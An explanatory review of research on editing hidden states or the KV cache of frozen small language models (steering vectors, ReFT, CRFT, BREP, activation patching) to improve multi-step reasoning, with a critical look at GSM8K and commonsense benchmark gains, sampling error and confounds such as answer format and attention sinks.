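# Can editing a few hidden states make a small language model reason in steps, with its weights frozen?

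## What is edited, where, and what would count as success

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. To make each prediction, it computes a vector of numbers for every token at every layer of the network. These vectors are its hidden states, or activations. An edit, or intervention, changes a hidden state while the model runs and lets the computation continue from the changed value. The experiments below use a few edits to get small language models to solve problems that take several steps, mostly school arithmetic and commonsense questions. The models are called frozen because their own weights, the numbers set by training, do not change, even when the experimenter trains a small component alongside them.

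An easy way to get a model to write steps, without editing its hidden states, is to ask for them. A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A CoT prompt asks for those steps, often with no more than "Let's think step by step", while a direct prompt asks for the answer alone. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, measured 8.7% accuracy for LLaMA 3.1 8B under a direct prompt and 84.6% under a CoT prompt. An edit that only switched a model from answering at once to writing steps could therefore look like a huge gain in reasoning. Experimenters can also put worked examples, called shots, before the question, so a two-shot prompt has two examples and a zero-shot prompt has none.

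"Small" here means roughly 0.36 to 14 billion parameters (weights), and mostly 1 to 8 billion. The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, is used in Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. Small models are appealing partly because they take little compute to run many times. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that they may also have reasoning abilities they do not show without specific guidance, and the experiments are largely meant to test this.

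### The grid of positions and layers

The model's computation can be drawn as a grid, with one column per token from left to right and one row per layer from bottom to top. A token's position is its column's place from left to right. Each cell holds one hidden state, so a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model fills 3,200 cells.

Within a column, each layer adds an update to the state below it, so the state at any height is the token's initial vector plus every update so far, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind the models discussed here, only attention moves information from one position's column to another's, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on that fact. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

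In attention, the model computes a key and a value from the hidden state at each position. The key indicates what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself. To process the current position, the model also computes a query from its hidden state, compares the query with the keys of earlier positions, and adds in their values in proportion to the match. The keys and values of past tokens no longer change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Experimenters can use the cache as a second place to intervene, altering a token's stored key and value without changing that token's hidden states.

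Suppose someone edits the hidden state of the last prompt token just after layer 17. Layers 18 to 32 then process a different input at that position, which may change the first answer token. Attention can also carry the changed states to every later position, from layer 18 upwards. If the first answer token does change, the new token is the input to the first layer at the next position, so every layer is affected from then on. One edit can therefore affect everything the model goes on to write, but how it does so depends on the layer. If the edit is to the final layer's output, no later layer can read it through attention. At the last prompt token, such an edit can directly change only the choice of the next token, and any further effect has to come through the text.

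The grid also helps explain why written steps help. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head in a low layer cannot use something that an earlier position worked out only in a higher layer. If the model works out an intermediate total near the top of a column, the low layers of later columns cannot use it unless the model writes the total as a token, which returns it to the bottom of the grid. An edit might cause more of this writing or make some of it unnecessary. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, but the number of tokens in the answer helps.

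### Three ways to obtain an edit

The simplest recipe is to average differences between runs. Belitsky and colleagues make pairs of prompts that contain the same worked examples, once with the reasoning steps and once with only the final answers. They run the model on both, take the keys and values at the last prompt token, subtract, and average over the pairs:

$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_l(p_i^+) - f_l(p_i^-)\right]$$

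Here $p_i^+$ is the prompt with steps, $p_i^-$ the one without, and $f_l$ the vector that the model computes at layer $l$. Whatever belongs to a single question tends to cancel, and what the prompts with steps have in common remains. The result is a steering vector, which the experimenters multiply by a chosen strength and add to the cache when a new question comes in. (The more usual version of the method takes hidden states and adds the vector to hidden states.)

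A second recipe trains the edit by gradient descent. The family of methods is representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, and Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, use this form of it:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions among the thousands of dimensions of the hidden state $h$. The term $Rh$ gives the state's current position along those directions, and the edit replaces it with $Wh + b$, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. During training, the model works through problems with known solutions. The training program measures how far the model's predictions are from the solution text and passes the error back through the frozen layers to adjust only $R$, $W$ and $b$. The model's own weights never change, so removing the function $\Phi$ restores the original model. Learning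 still takes place, but in $\Phi$, whose numbers are fitted to worked solutions and can hold something learned from them.

The third recipe is copying, or activation patching. Mehrafarin and colleagues run the same question under a CoT prompt and a direct prompt. They save the hidden state of one token in the chain, at one layer, and use it to replace the state at the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer. The model then generates as usual. This requires no averaging or training, but it saves no work because it first needs a full chain of thought for that question. Its purpose is to find out what a single state contains.

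### How few is a few

By default, Huang and colleagues edit up to 14 positions in each of 32 layers, to match a ReFT setting that edits the first seven and last seven positions. Their method selects positions by a threshold and fills the list with blanks when fewer than 14 pass. In a 100-token prompt, the maximum is 448 of 3,200 hidden states, or 14%. A single patch changes one state, or about 0.03%. Cache steering is in between, since it edits one position in every layer, or 32 keys and 32 values in a 32-layer model.

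The number of edits described as "a few hidden states" thus varies more than 400-fold. The percentage also depends on the prompt's length, and on a 400-token prompt the same 448 states are only 3.5%. The count is at best a loose guide to influence, because a single edit at the last prompt position directly affects the first token of the answer, while an edit to a comma in the middle of the question does not.

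### The questions

GSM8K is the most common test, and the most useful one here. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and 1,319 of them form the test split. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 96 in all, and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three samples they print seems to be among them. It starts with 36 cans of soda, of which three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That should leave 14, but the answer key has 11.

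SVAMP is easier, since no problem needs more than two operations and the average is 1.24. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, found that solvers of the time could answer most problems in older collections with the question deleted, so they wrote 1,000 variations on existing problems. Some reorder the text or add an irrelevant detail without changing the calculation, and others change the wording slightly so that a different calculation is needed. For example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and the task is to find how many Jack has after Mary gives him 3. AQuA, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), is harder and offers five options per question. A typical problem is to find the probability that two cards from a pack of 52 are both kings (1/221).

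The commonsense sets vary more in what they demand. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduces StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps but do not mention them. Answering "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" requires identifying the penguin's habitat, the conditions there, and whether Miami has them. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has questions with five options, such as "Where would I not want a fox?" (a hen house). *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests the choice between two ways of reaching a practical goal, such as making an outdoor pillow by blowing into either a tin can or a trash bag and then tying it with a rubber band.

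A person can answer the fox and pillow questions almost immediately, so a gain on CommonsenseQA or PIQA, whatever its size, is weaker evidence of reasoning in steps than a gain on GSM8K or StrategyQA. Scores also need to be compared with guessing, which gives 50% on PIQA, about 50% on StrategyQA, 20% on CommonsenseQA and AQuA, and almost nothing on GSM8K and SVAMP, where the model has to produce a number. SmolLM2-360M scores 50.38% on PIQA before any edit, about the same as guessing.

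### Four explanations of a gain

Suppose an edit raises accuracy on GSM8K by five points. The edit may have brought out an ability the model already had. In that case, it has roughly the same effect as a CoT prompt and should add little when the model is already writing out its steps.

The edited model may instead have learned an answer format. On GSM8K, Belitsky and colleagues take the final number in the output as the answer. A model that correctly gives each person 6 cookies and then adds a remark about the 16 guests is marked wrong, because 16 is the last number. Training on solutions that all end in the same way would fix this without improving the arithmetic. Worked examples in the prompt also show the format, so a gain that persists when the prompt includes a few of them is harder to attribute to format.

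A trained edit could also have learned new content, such as facts or routines for the types of problem in its training set. Its small size limits how much it could learn but doesn't rule this out. The trained part in Huang and colleagues' method has 0.016% as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B, which is still about a million. The obvious check is to try the edit on problems unlike those it was trained on. If a copied state improves the model's reasoning, outside content is a much less likely explanation, because the state comes from the same model working on the same question.

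Some experiments use the correct answer to build the edit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, sort the hidden states from a question's chain of thought by whether copying them produces the correct answer, then build the edit for that same question from the two groups. This method requires knowing the answer in advance, and the gain disappears when they average the edits over a task. The experiment shows that there is a state from which the frozen model reaches the right answer, but not how to find that state for a new problem.

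More than one of these can be true of the same result, so what counts as success depends on the claim. To show that an edit can make a model use an ability it already has, it is enough for the edited model to come near the accuracy of a CoT prompt when given a direct prompt, provided the edit was made without using the test answers. To show that an edit makes the model reason better than it does on request, the edited model has to beat the CoT prompt by more than a tidier answer format would explain.

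### Sampling error

A gain can also be due to chance, because the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K are only a sample of the similar problems that could have been written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different accuracy. For answers scored as right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. For an accuracy of 30% on 1,319 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from roughly 27.5% to 32.5%.

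The difference between two scores includes the error in both. Treating the two runs as independent gives a rise from 30% to 33% a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true change could be zero. But both runs face the same questions, and Miller recommends taking the difference question by question. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, and the range around the same 3-point rise no longer includes zero. Readers can rarely do this calculation themselves, because it needs the result on every question. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the usual practice as publishing one accuracy figure per model and calling the higher one better.

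On AQuA, with 250 test questions, the standard error at 30% accuracy is 2.9 points, so a gain of 5 points there is weaker evidence than a gain of 3 on GSM8K. These standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs and the advantage of trying several layers and strengths and keeping the best. Belitsky and colleagues test six models on four benchmarks, and at the 5% level even a useless edit would be likely to show a "significant" difference in about one of those 24 pairs.

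## Trained edits at selected prompt positions

Representation fine-tuning grew out of a form of activation patching that takes a hidden state's values along a few directions in one run and copies them into another. If the second run's output changes to match the copied values, those directions carry the relevant information. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) replaced the copied values with the output of a small function, trained to make the frozen model more likely to write the right answer.

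They edited only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and chose how many by testing different numbers on 300 held-out GSM8K training problems. They advise editing several positions, because editing only one always did worse, but not too many, because that can slow training. The model computes the edited states once, while it processes the prompt, and then attends to them as it generates the answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors for a few prompt tokens to make a model bring up a chosen concept. It describes both methods as working mainly by editing the KV cache indirectly.

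On eight commonsense tests, LLaMA-7B averaged 80.2% with ReFT and 74.7% with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. The number of trained parameters was 0.031% of the model's total for ReFT and 0.826% for LoRA. LoRA did better on arithmetic, averaging 46.9% over four tests against ReFT's 42.6%. On GSM8K, LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% with LoRA and 26.0% with ReFT, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 47.5% with LoRA and 38.1% with ReFT. The ReFT scores are averages of three training runs.

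The two kinds of test also differed in that the model answered commonsense questions directly but wrote a chain of thought for arithmetic. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit at prompt positions has less effect on a long answer, and that the arithmetic is also harder. They give no scores for the unedited LLaMA models on these tests, so their tables compare training methods but don't show how much any of them improved the scores.

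### The edit, term by term

As before, the function is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

In LLaMA-7B the state $h$ has 4,096 numbers. With the usual setting of eight directions, $Rh$ gives the eight old values and $Wh + b$ gives the eight new ones, each of which depends on the whole state. The rows of $R$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, so changing one value does not affect the other seven. $R^\top$ converts the eight differences between new and old values into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the function adds to $h$.

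For example, let the state be $h = (3, 4)$, with a single direction $R = (1, 0)$, so that $Rh = 3$. If $W = (0, 1)$ and $b = 1$, the target is $Wh + b = 4 + 1 = 5$, the change is $5 - 3 = 2$, and the edited state is $(5, 4)$. The edit uses the second number to compute the new value of the first, but leaves the second unchanged.

That dependence on the state improves accuracy. Wu and colleagues retrained the edit on LLaMA-7B with terms removed and tested it on GSM8K. Adding the same learned vector to every state ($h + R^\top b$) scored 14.2%, and overwriting the chosen directions with constants ($h + R^\top(b - Rh)$) scored 21.2%. The full function scored 26.0%, and a version without the subtraction, $h + R^\top(Wh + b)$, scored 27.4%. The last two scores should be close, because $Wh - Rh = (W - R)h$ and training can absorb the difference into $W$.

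Wu and colleagues trained a one-direction edit with 4,097 parameters, at one layer of the last prompt token, to make LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At most layers, the edit reproduced the first 2,048 tokens perfectly. The book was very probably in the model's training data, and the model did much worse on a version with the words scrambled, so the edit was mostly retrieving text the model had already learned. But it also reproduced sequences of up to 128 random tokens, which the model cannot have learned beforehand. The edits trained on arithmetic have hundreds of times as many parameters. A trained edit can therefore both retrieve what the model has learned and add something new, and a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

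### Choosing positions by attention

Huang and colleagues keep this function and change where it applies. They argue that ReFT's fixed positions have an uncertain effect on the answer, and that certain critical states in each layer matter far more. Their method, Critical Representation Fine-Tuning (CRFT), looks for these states in each prompt. They call a state critical if a small change to it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Their example is a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. Changing "per day" to "a day" in the question switches LLaMA-2-13B's answer between 18 dollars, which is correct, and 26 dollars, which leaves out the eggs used for baking.

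Testing every state like this would take a separate run for each, so CRFT relies on a stand-in. Picture a table for each layer in which the entry $\text{Info}(i,j)$ measures how much position $i$ draws from position $j$. One rule selects a state that draws mostly on itself, on the theory that it has already gathered important information. The other selects a state that many positions draw on:

$$\text{Info}(i,i) > \alpha \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n+k-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{n+k}\text{Info}(i,j) > \beta$$

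Here $n$ is the number of prompt tokens and $k$ the number of output tokens. Both thresholds default to 0.05. The second expression averages the attention that position $j$ receives from itself and every later position.

Huang and colleagues score positions under each rule in two ways. The first uses the attention weight. The second, saliency, multiplies the weight by a gradient that measures how strongly the model's loss responds to it. They compute that loss against the token the model predicts, so the correct answer doesn't affect which positions are chosen. They also try the union of the two rules. They run each combination in two versions, for twelve variants in total. One version considers all positions at each layer, and the other considers only those selected at the layer below.

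The self-attention rule selects the first token in every prompt, even though that token's state takes in nothing from other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) points out that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention to itself is always 1. The rule also favors other early tokens, but less strongly. If attention were perfectly even, position $i$ would give itself a weight of $1/i$, and the first 19 positions would all pass a threshold of 0.05. When more than 14 states pass, CRFT by default keeps 14 of them in order of position. If it counts from the start of the prompt, it will often edit the same early tokens as ReFT.

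### The gain on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues trained CRFT on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B with 12 passes through roughly 7,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, which took four hours on one GPU. The unedited model scored 14.6% on the test problems, ReFT 29.0%, the best two CRFT variants 32.8% each, and LoRA 38.5%. The other three models they tried gained less from CRFT. They report that CRFT trains half as many parameters as ReFT, 0.016% of the model's total against 0.031%, but their printed formula, with eight directions in each of 32 layers, gives 0.031% for both.

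The 18.2-point gain over the unedited model is far too large to be chance, but the 3.8-point gain over ReFT might be. It barely exceeds the margin of error of about 3.5 points for two independent runs, and it is based on the best of twelve results, 32.8%. The twelve average 31.3%, which is 2.3 points above ReFT. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, less than the standard error of any one result, so there is little reason to think that one way of choosing positions is better than another.

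Huang and colleagues list a single training seed, 42, for CRFT. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so another seed would give a somewhat different edit. Wu and colleagues average three runs for ReFT, which gives some idea of this variation, but there is no equivalent for CRFT.

### Random positions

As a control, Huang and colleagues trained the edit at random positions, using eleven seeds from 37 to 47. Accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 28.1% and averaged 26.8%. Training at random positions therefore gave a gain of 12.2 points over the unedited model, about two-thirds of the 18.2-point gain from the best CRFT variant.

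Position still seems to matter. The worst CRFT variant (29.6%) and ReFT (29.0%) both beat the best run with random positions. On average, edits at random positions gained about 12 points over no edit, ReFT's fixed positions added another 2, and CRFT's selected positions added 2 more. Training an edit somewhere in the prompt therefore matters much more than choosing its position.

It is also doubtful that the selected positions do better because they are critical. If more than 14 states pass the threshold, some have to be dropped. Keeping states in order of position gave 29.6%, keeping those with the highest scores gave 28.7%, and choosing among them at random gave 23.1%. All eleven runs that ignored the scores did better than 23.1%. If a high score made a state worth editing, choosing at random among the high-scoring states should beat choosing at random among all states.

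My guess at the reason would be consistency, if a guess is allowed at all.

The same function edits every selected position in a layer, which is presumably easier if those positions hold similar content from one question to the next. This is true of ReFT's positions, because the GSM8K prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step and then give the final number, so the last seven positions always fall on the same words. Keeping states in order of position would also give more regular choices than a random draw. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by choosing positions at random once and editing those same positions for every question.

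In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped create ReFT, apply a version of the edit to every prompt token rather than to selected positions.

### The other tests

Huang and colleagues also tested eight of the twelve variants on three more arithmetic datasets and four commonsense datasets. They trained the arithmetic edits on a mixture of word problems, and the commonsense edits on 60,000 questions with written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA-2-7B, with averages computed from their scores.

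| Test | ReFT | CRFT, average of eight | CRFT, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 21.7 | 25.9 | 22.8–27.6 |
| MAWPS | 80.7 | 80.7 | 78.6–84.5 |
| SVAMP | 52.2 | 52.8 | 52.3–53.4 |
| BoolQ | 50.7 | 59.0 | 53.7–62.0 |
| SocialIQA | 61.2 | 63.5 | 52.8–67.4 |
| WinoGrande | 51.7 | 58.1 | 51.8–68.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 50.6–66.4 |

MAWPS is another collection of word problems. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, SocialIQA has questions about people's actions and their consequences, OpenBookQA has science questions, and WinoGrande has sentences with a blank and two ways to fill it. On MAWPS, SVAMP and OpenBookQA, choosing positions made almost no difference on average. It helped most on BoolQ and WinoGrande, where ReFT was hardly better than guessing.

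The commonsense scores are also very unstable. Two versions of one rule, which selects states by average attention from later positions, differ only in whether a state must also have passed at the layer below. They scored 68.4% and 51.8% on WinoGrande, but 50.6% and 66.4% on OpenBookQA. Picking the best variant for each test after seeing the results would make CRFT look much better than it is.

None of these rows includes a score for the unedited model, so they cannot show what the edit added. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matters more than the positions. With ordinary ReFT, they had reported 84.5% on WinoGrande and 71.1% on BoolQ for Llama-2 7B, well above anything in the table. They trained on 170,000 questions with answers but no reasoning, including training questions from those two tests. Huang and colleagues' training set includes reasoning but has no questions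 from either test.

### Noise, thresholds and the first token

To test whether the selected states are critical, Huang and colleagues ranked the states in each layer by self-attention score and added noise to either the top five or the bottom five. Of the problems it had originally solved, the model still solved 21.1% with a noise level of 0.02 on the top five, and 74.1% with the same noise level on the bottom five.

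The gap is large, but the top five always include the first token, which often carries little meaning yet draws heavy attention from later tokens. This pattern is called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing the sink made models consistently worse, while weakening it moderately made them better. Noise on the first token could therefore damage the model's answers to any question. Repeating the test without that token would show how much of the gap remains. Even then, training a state may not improve the answer just because disturbing that state breaks it.

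In the last layer of the CRFT-trained model, the first token receives less attention than before training. Huang and colleagues interpret this as information moving more freely between the other tokens, but the same finding suggests that some of the gain might instead come from a weaker attention sink. If so, other edits that include the first token, such as ReFT's, could produce that gain too.

The threshold experiment also suggests that the first token matters. Accuracy was 24.7% with a threshold of 1.0, 30.0% with 0.25, 29.6% with 0.05 and 33.2% with 0.01. No attention weight can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.0 should select nothing, or only the first token if the program counts ties. Yet the model gained 10 points at that threshold. If the first token was responsible, the edit would have worked like a fixed instruction and could not have depended on the question, because that token's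 state is the same in every prompt that begins with it.

The 33.2% at the other end is less impressive than it looks, because all twelve of Huang and colleagues' variants averaged 31.7% with a threshold of 0.01, only 0.4 points higher than with 0.05.

The number of edited positions per layer also made little difference. Accuracy was 29.6% with 14 positions, 30.3% with 20 and 27.7% with 30. Huang and colleagues conclude that 20 is best and that too many positions make the edit harder to learn, which fits Wu and colleagues' advice. But differences this small could be due to chance.

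### What the edit changed in the answers

The unedited model scored 14.6% with a prompt that already included an instruction to think step by step, so the edit did not simply switch on a chain of thought. A worked example in the paper's appendix helps show what changed. Marie spends 50 dollars on a chicken meal for 12 dollars, five packs of milk at 3 dollars each, four apples at 1.50 each, and some boxes of pizza at 8.50 each. The milk comes to 15 dollars and the apples to 6, so everything except the pizza costs 33. That leaves 17 dollars, enough for two boxes.

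The unedited LLaMA-2-7B gets all of those amounts right, including the 17 dollars, but then writes that this equals 4 boxes. With ReFT, the model adds 12 and 15 to get 25, makes two more mistakes, and ends with 1.9 boxes. With CRFT, it gets the same amounts as the unedited model, divides 17 by 8.5, and answers 2.

So the model could already plan this solution and do most of the arithmetic. The edit corrected one division, and the way the answer is written may explain how. The unedited model gives the number of boxes before mentioning the price, so it never writes the division down. In the CRFT answer, the full calculation comes before the result and is repeated inside double angle brackets, a notation used in GSM8K's own solutions. The ReFT answer also has these brackets, but with wrong sums inside, so no calculator was filling in the results. The edits seem to have picked up this format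 from the training solutions, in which each calculation is written out before its result. Writing out the calculation can also improve the arithmetic, since the model no longer has to produce the result in one go.

The other examples are mixed. In one, a mailman has 38 pieces of junk mail for each block, and a block has 19 houses. The unedited model correctly gives each house 2 pieces, then adds a confused remark about 78 blocks and ends with a total of 156. A program that reads the last number would mark this wrong, while the CRFT answer ends with 2. In a map problem where 1 cm stands for 25 km, the unedited model converts 7 cm to 0.28 km, and with CRFT it gets the correct 175 km. The unedited model's error here is in its reasoning, so a change in layout would not fix it. Some of the remaining comparisons are unusable because the paper prints an answer to a different question. For instance,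 the unedited model's answer to a problem about the shadows of two ants discusses a ribbon.

The commonsense answers contain little reasoning. In the SocialIQA and OpenBookQA examples, the CRFT model only names an option, even though its training data included written reasoning.

The layer experiment also suggests that a good part of the gain comes from how the model starts its answer. Editing only the first of the 32 layers raised accuracy from 14.6% to 24.9%. Editing the first 16 layers gave 30.5%, the last 16 gave 24.6%, and all 32 gave 29.6%. Editing only the final layer still gave 22.7%, a gain of 8 points, although no layers follow it to process the edit. If CRFT changes a layer's output, as ReFT does, an edit to the final layer can directly affect only the first token of the answer. If it changes the layer's input, that layer's attention can still carry the change to later tokens.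 In the pizza problem, the unedited model opens with "Great, let's break it down step by step", while the CRFT model opens with the cost of the milk. A different first word may be enough to start the model on a GSM8K-style solution, which it then continues from its own text.

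## Trained edits limited to the first tokens of the answer

If much of a trained edit's effect comes from changing how an answer begins, the edit may not be needed for the rest. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that continuing to apply it does harm. Their method, BREP, edits the hidden states at about the first eight tokens of the answer and lets the frozen model write the rest without edits.

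The edit is simpler than low-rank ReFT. At each layer, it multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned factor and then adds a learned vector. Training barely changes the factors, so Liang and colleagues treat the edit as a constant shift, the same for every question and token. (A constant shift was the weakest of the four versions that Wu and colleagues tried on LLaMA-7B.) An earlier method called RED applies the same edit throughout the answer, and most of the diagnosis below uses RED as the "ordinary" ReFT.

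### Misleading openings

To test whether the edited model starts its answers badly, Liang and colleagues had it write the first 1 to 64 tokens of answers to 100 GSM8K problems, then had the unedited model finish each answer ten times. The unedited Llama model got 53.4% right when it wrote the whole answer, 48.4% when the edited model wrote the first token, between 45.7% and 51.2% when it wrote the first 4 to 32, and 38.3% when it wrote the first 64. For a Qwen model, accuracy fell from 73.0% without an edited opening to 43.0% with 64 edited tokens.

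With only 100 problems, the smaller drops could be chance. The drops at 64 tokens are too big to be chance, but 64 tokens is enough to include some of the calculations, so the unedited model may be continuing from wrong numbers rather than a bad plan. The unedited scores are also puzzling, because the same models score 80% or more in the main results.

The printed example doesn't settle the question either. In the problem, a farm has 30 cows and half as many sheep as a zoo, and the zoo has 20 sheep and twice as many cows as the farm, which makes 120 animals in total. The edited model's opening uses $x$ for the farm's cows and $2x$ for the zoo's, then states that the farm has 30. This is all true, but the opening is labeled "error". The unedited model's opening is labeled "correct", although it first gives the farm 20 cows and then calculates with 30.

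### A shift in the number direction

The second half of the diagnosis relies on Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, to read off the values in addition questions. A probe with weights $N$ and constant $d$ gives the reading

$$P = N\cdot h + d$$

If an edit adds a vector $a$ to the hidden state, the reading becomes

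$$\hat P = N\cdot(h+a) + d = P + N\cdot a$$

Only the part of $a$ that lies along $N$ changes the reading. If $a = cN$, the reading moves by $c\lVert N\rVert^2$. The probes predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, so a shift of 0.01 multiplies the value by about 1.007, and a reading of 1,000 becomes about 1,007.

Liang and colleagues then add up the shifts from all the layers. This assumes that the direction $N$ is the same in every layer and that no layer corrects the shift from the one before, whereas Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer. The sum is over layers, not tokens, so the claim that errors build up over a long answer needs a further step. It is plausible that once the model has written a wrong number, later steps use it.

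Liang and colleagues tested how large a shift does damage by pushing the hidden states along the number direction while the model added four-digit numbers. They counted an error whenever the push made the answer larger, as when 1234 + 4321 went from 5555 to 5560. They set the critical threshold at a push of 0.04, above which there were more than 5 errors per 1,000 sums. At that low error rate, an answer with five calculations would go wrong about 2.5% of the time, whereas RED lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by 6.2 points. But larger pushes cause more errors. When Zhu and colleagues used a push of 2 on six layers of another model, Mistral-7B, the answer increased in 73% of cases.

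More than 1,000 of RED's shifts were above 0.04, but some would be above it by chance. RED's learned vectors have an average length of 1.07, and a vector of that length pointing in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions would exceed 0.04 along any given line about once in 60 tries. A comparison with random directions would show whether RED specifically shifts how the model represents numbers. The probe is also imprecise for this purpose, since fewer than half of its readings in Zhu and colleagues' tests came within 1% of the true number, and the change from 5555 to 5560 is less than 0.1%.

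### Counting the errors

Liang and colleagues sorted 114 wrong answers from the edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In 21 (18.4%), the model confused or forgot a number from the question, which they attribute to the shift. Another 31 (27.2%) were calculation errors, so 45.6% of the wrong answers involved numbers. The other 62 were logic errors, misreadings of the question or invented data.

With BREP, the model gave 81 wrong answers. Errors involving numbers fell from 52 to 29, and other errors fell from 62 to 52. This fits the idea that BREP protects numbers, but the tally leaves out the unedited model, so we can't tell how many of the errors RED caused. A much more direct test would be to remove the part of the learned vector that lies along $N$ and check whether the 21 errors go away.

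Another measurement fits the diagnosis poorly. Liang and colleagues trained a different kind of probe to tell whether a statement matches the numbers in a question. If Dave won 10 more tickets, for example, the probe should accept "10 more" and reject "18 more". They conclude that RED makes the model less faithful to the numbers than the unedited model. Their scores show this in the last ten layers, where the unedited model averages 0.69 and RED 0.59. Over all 32 layers, the unedited model averages 0.55, RED 0.56 and BREP 0.72. BREP's higher average is hard to explain if all it does is avoid disturbing the numbers.

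### The remedy, step by step

BREP trains the edit to make only the first $k$ tokens of each worked solution more likely, where $k$ is usually 64. The loss is an average over tokens, so each of these tokens counts for more than it would if the edit were trained on the full solution.

At test time, the edit applies to the first $n$ tokens of the answer, usually eight, which amounts to 256 hidden states in a 32-layer model. The frozen model then generates the rest without edits, though it can still attend to the edited states in its cache. Liang and colleagues train on 64 tokens to edit eight, which is a little odd because, by their own reasoning, training tokens beyond the $n$th contaminate the learning signal.

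The last part is meant to keep the learned vector from growing too long. A feedback controller compares the vector's average length across layers with a target and calls the difference $e$. It then adjusts a weight $w$, which multiplies the training loss:

$$\Delta w = 0.1\,e + 0.0001\int e\,dt + 0.01\,\frac{de}{dt}, \qquad w \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(w\,(1+5\,\Delta w),\ 10^{-5},\ 10^{-1}\big)$$

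The target for Llama models is 1.0. At the start the vector's length is close to zero, so $e$ is about 1, $\Delta w$ is about 0.1, and $w$ grows by half at each step. If the vector overshoots the target, $e$ turns negative and $w$ shrinks, which slows the learning. The controller can speed up or slow down learning but can't reverse it, because a smaller loss still pushes the vector in the same direction.

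The vector's length came close to its target in only one of the five models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it reached 1.36 against a target of 1.5. It reached 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.14 in Qwen3-8B, also against a target of 1.5. When the vector is that far below target, the formula keeps raising $w$ until it reaches its ceiling of 0.1. In the four models that fell well short, the ceiling, the learning rate and the amount of training probably did more than the feedback to keep the vector short.

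### Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Liang and colleagues trained every method on 5,000 examples. The examples came from a mixture of school word problems for the first three tests in the table, and from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to harder problems with human ratings of each step, for the last two. MathQA is another set of word problems, MATH500 has 500 high-school problems, and AMC23 has 40 problems from a mathematics competition. All scores are percentages, and the unedited model was already instructed to think step by step.

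| Test | Unedited | RED | Low-rank ReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |
| SVAMP | 94.4 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 96.8 |
| MathQA | 72.8 | 67.5 | 57.0 | 73.3 |
| MATH500 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 42.6 | 63.5 |
| AMC23 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 42.5 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, BREP raised the model's accuracy by 4.3 points, which removed about a third of its errors. This gain is well outside the margin of error of about 2.3 points for two independent runs on the full test split. The gain of 3.7 points on MATH500 could be chance, since the margin there is about 6 points. On AMC23, the model solved 31 of the 40 problems with or without BREP. BREP's GSM8K gains on the other four models were smaller, ranging from 0.2 to 2.8 points.

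The unedited model was already writing out its steps, so BREP did more here than trigger a chain of thought. It is unclear whether BREP improved the reasoning or the layout of the answers.

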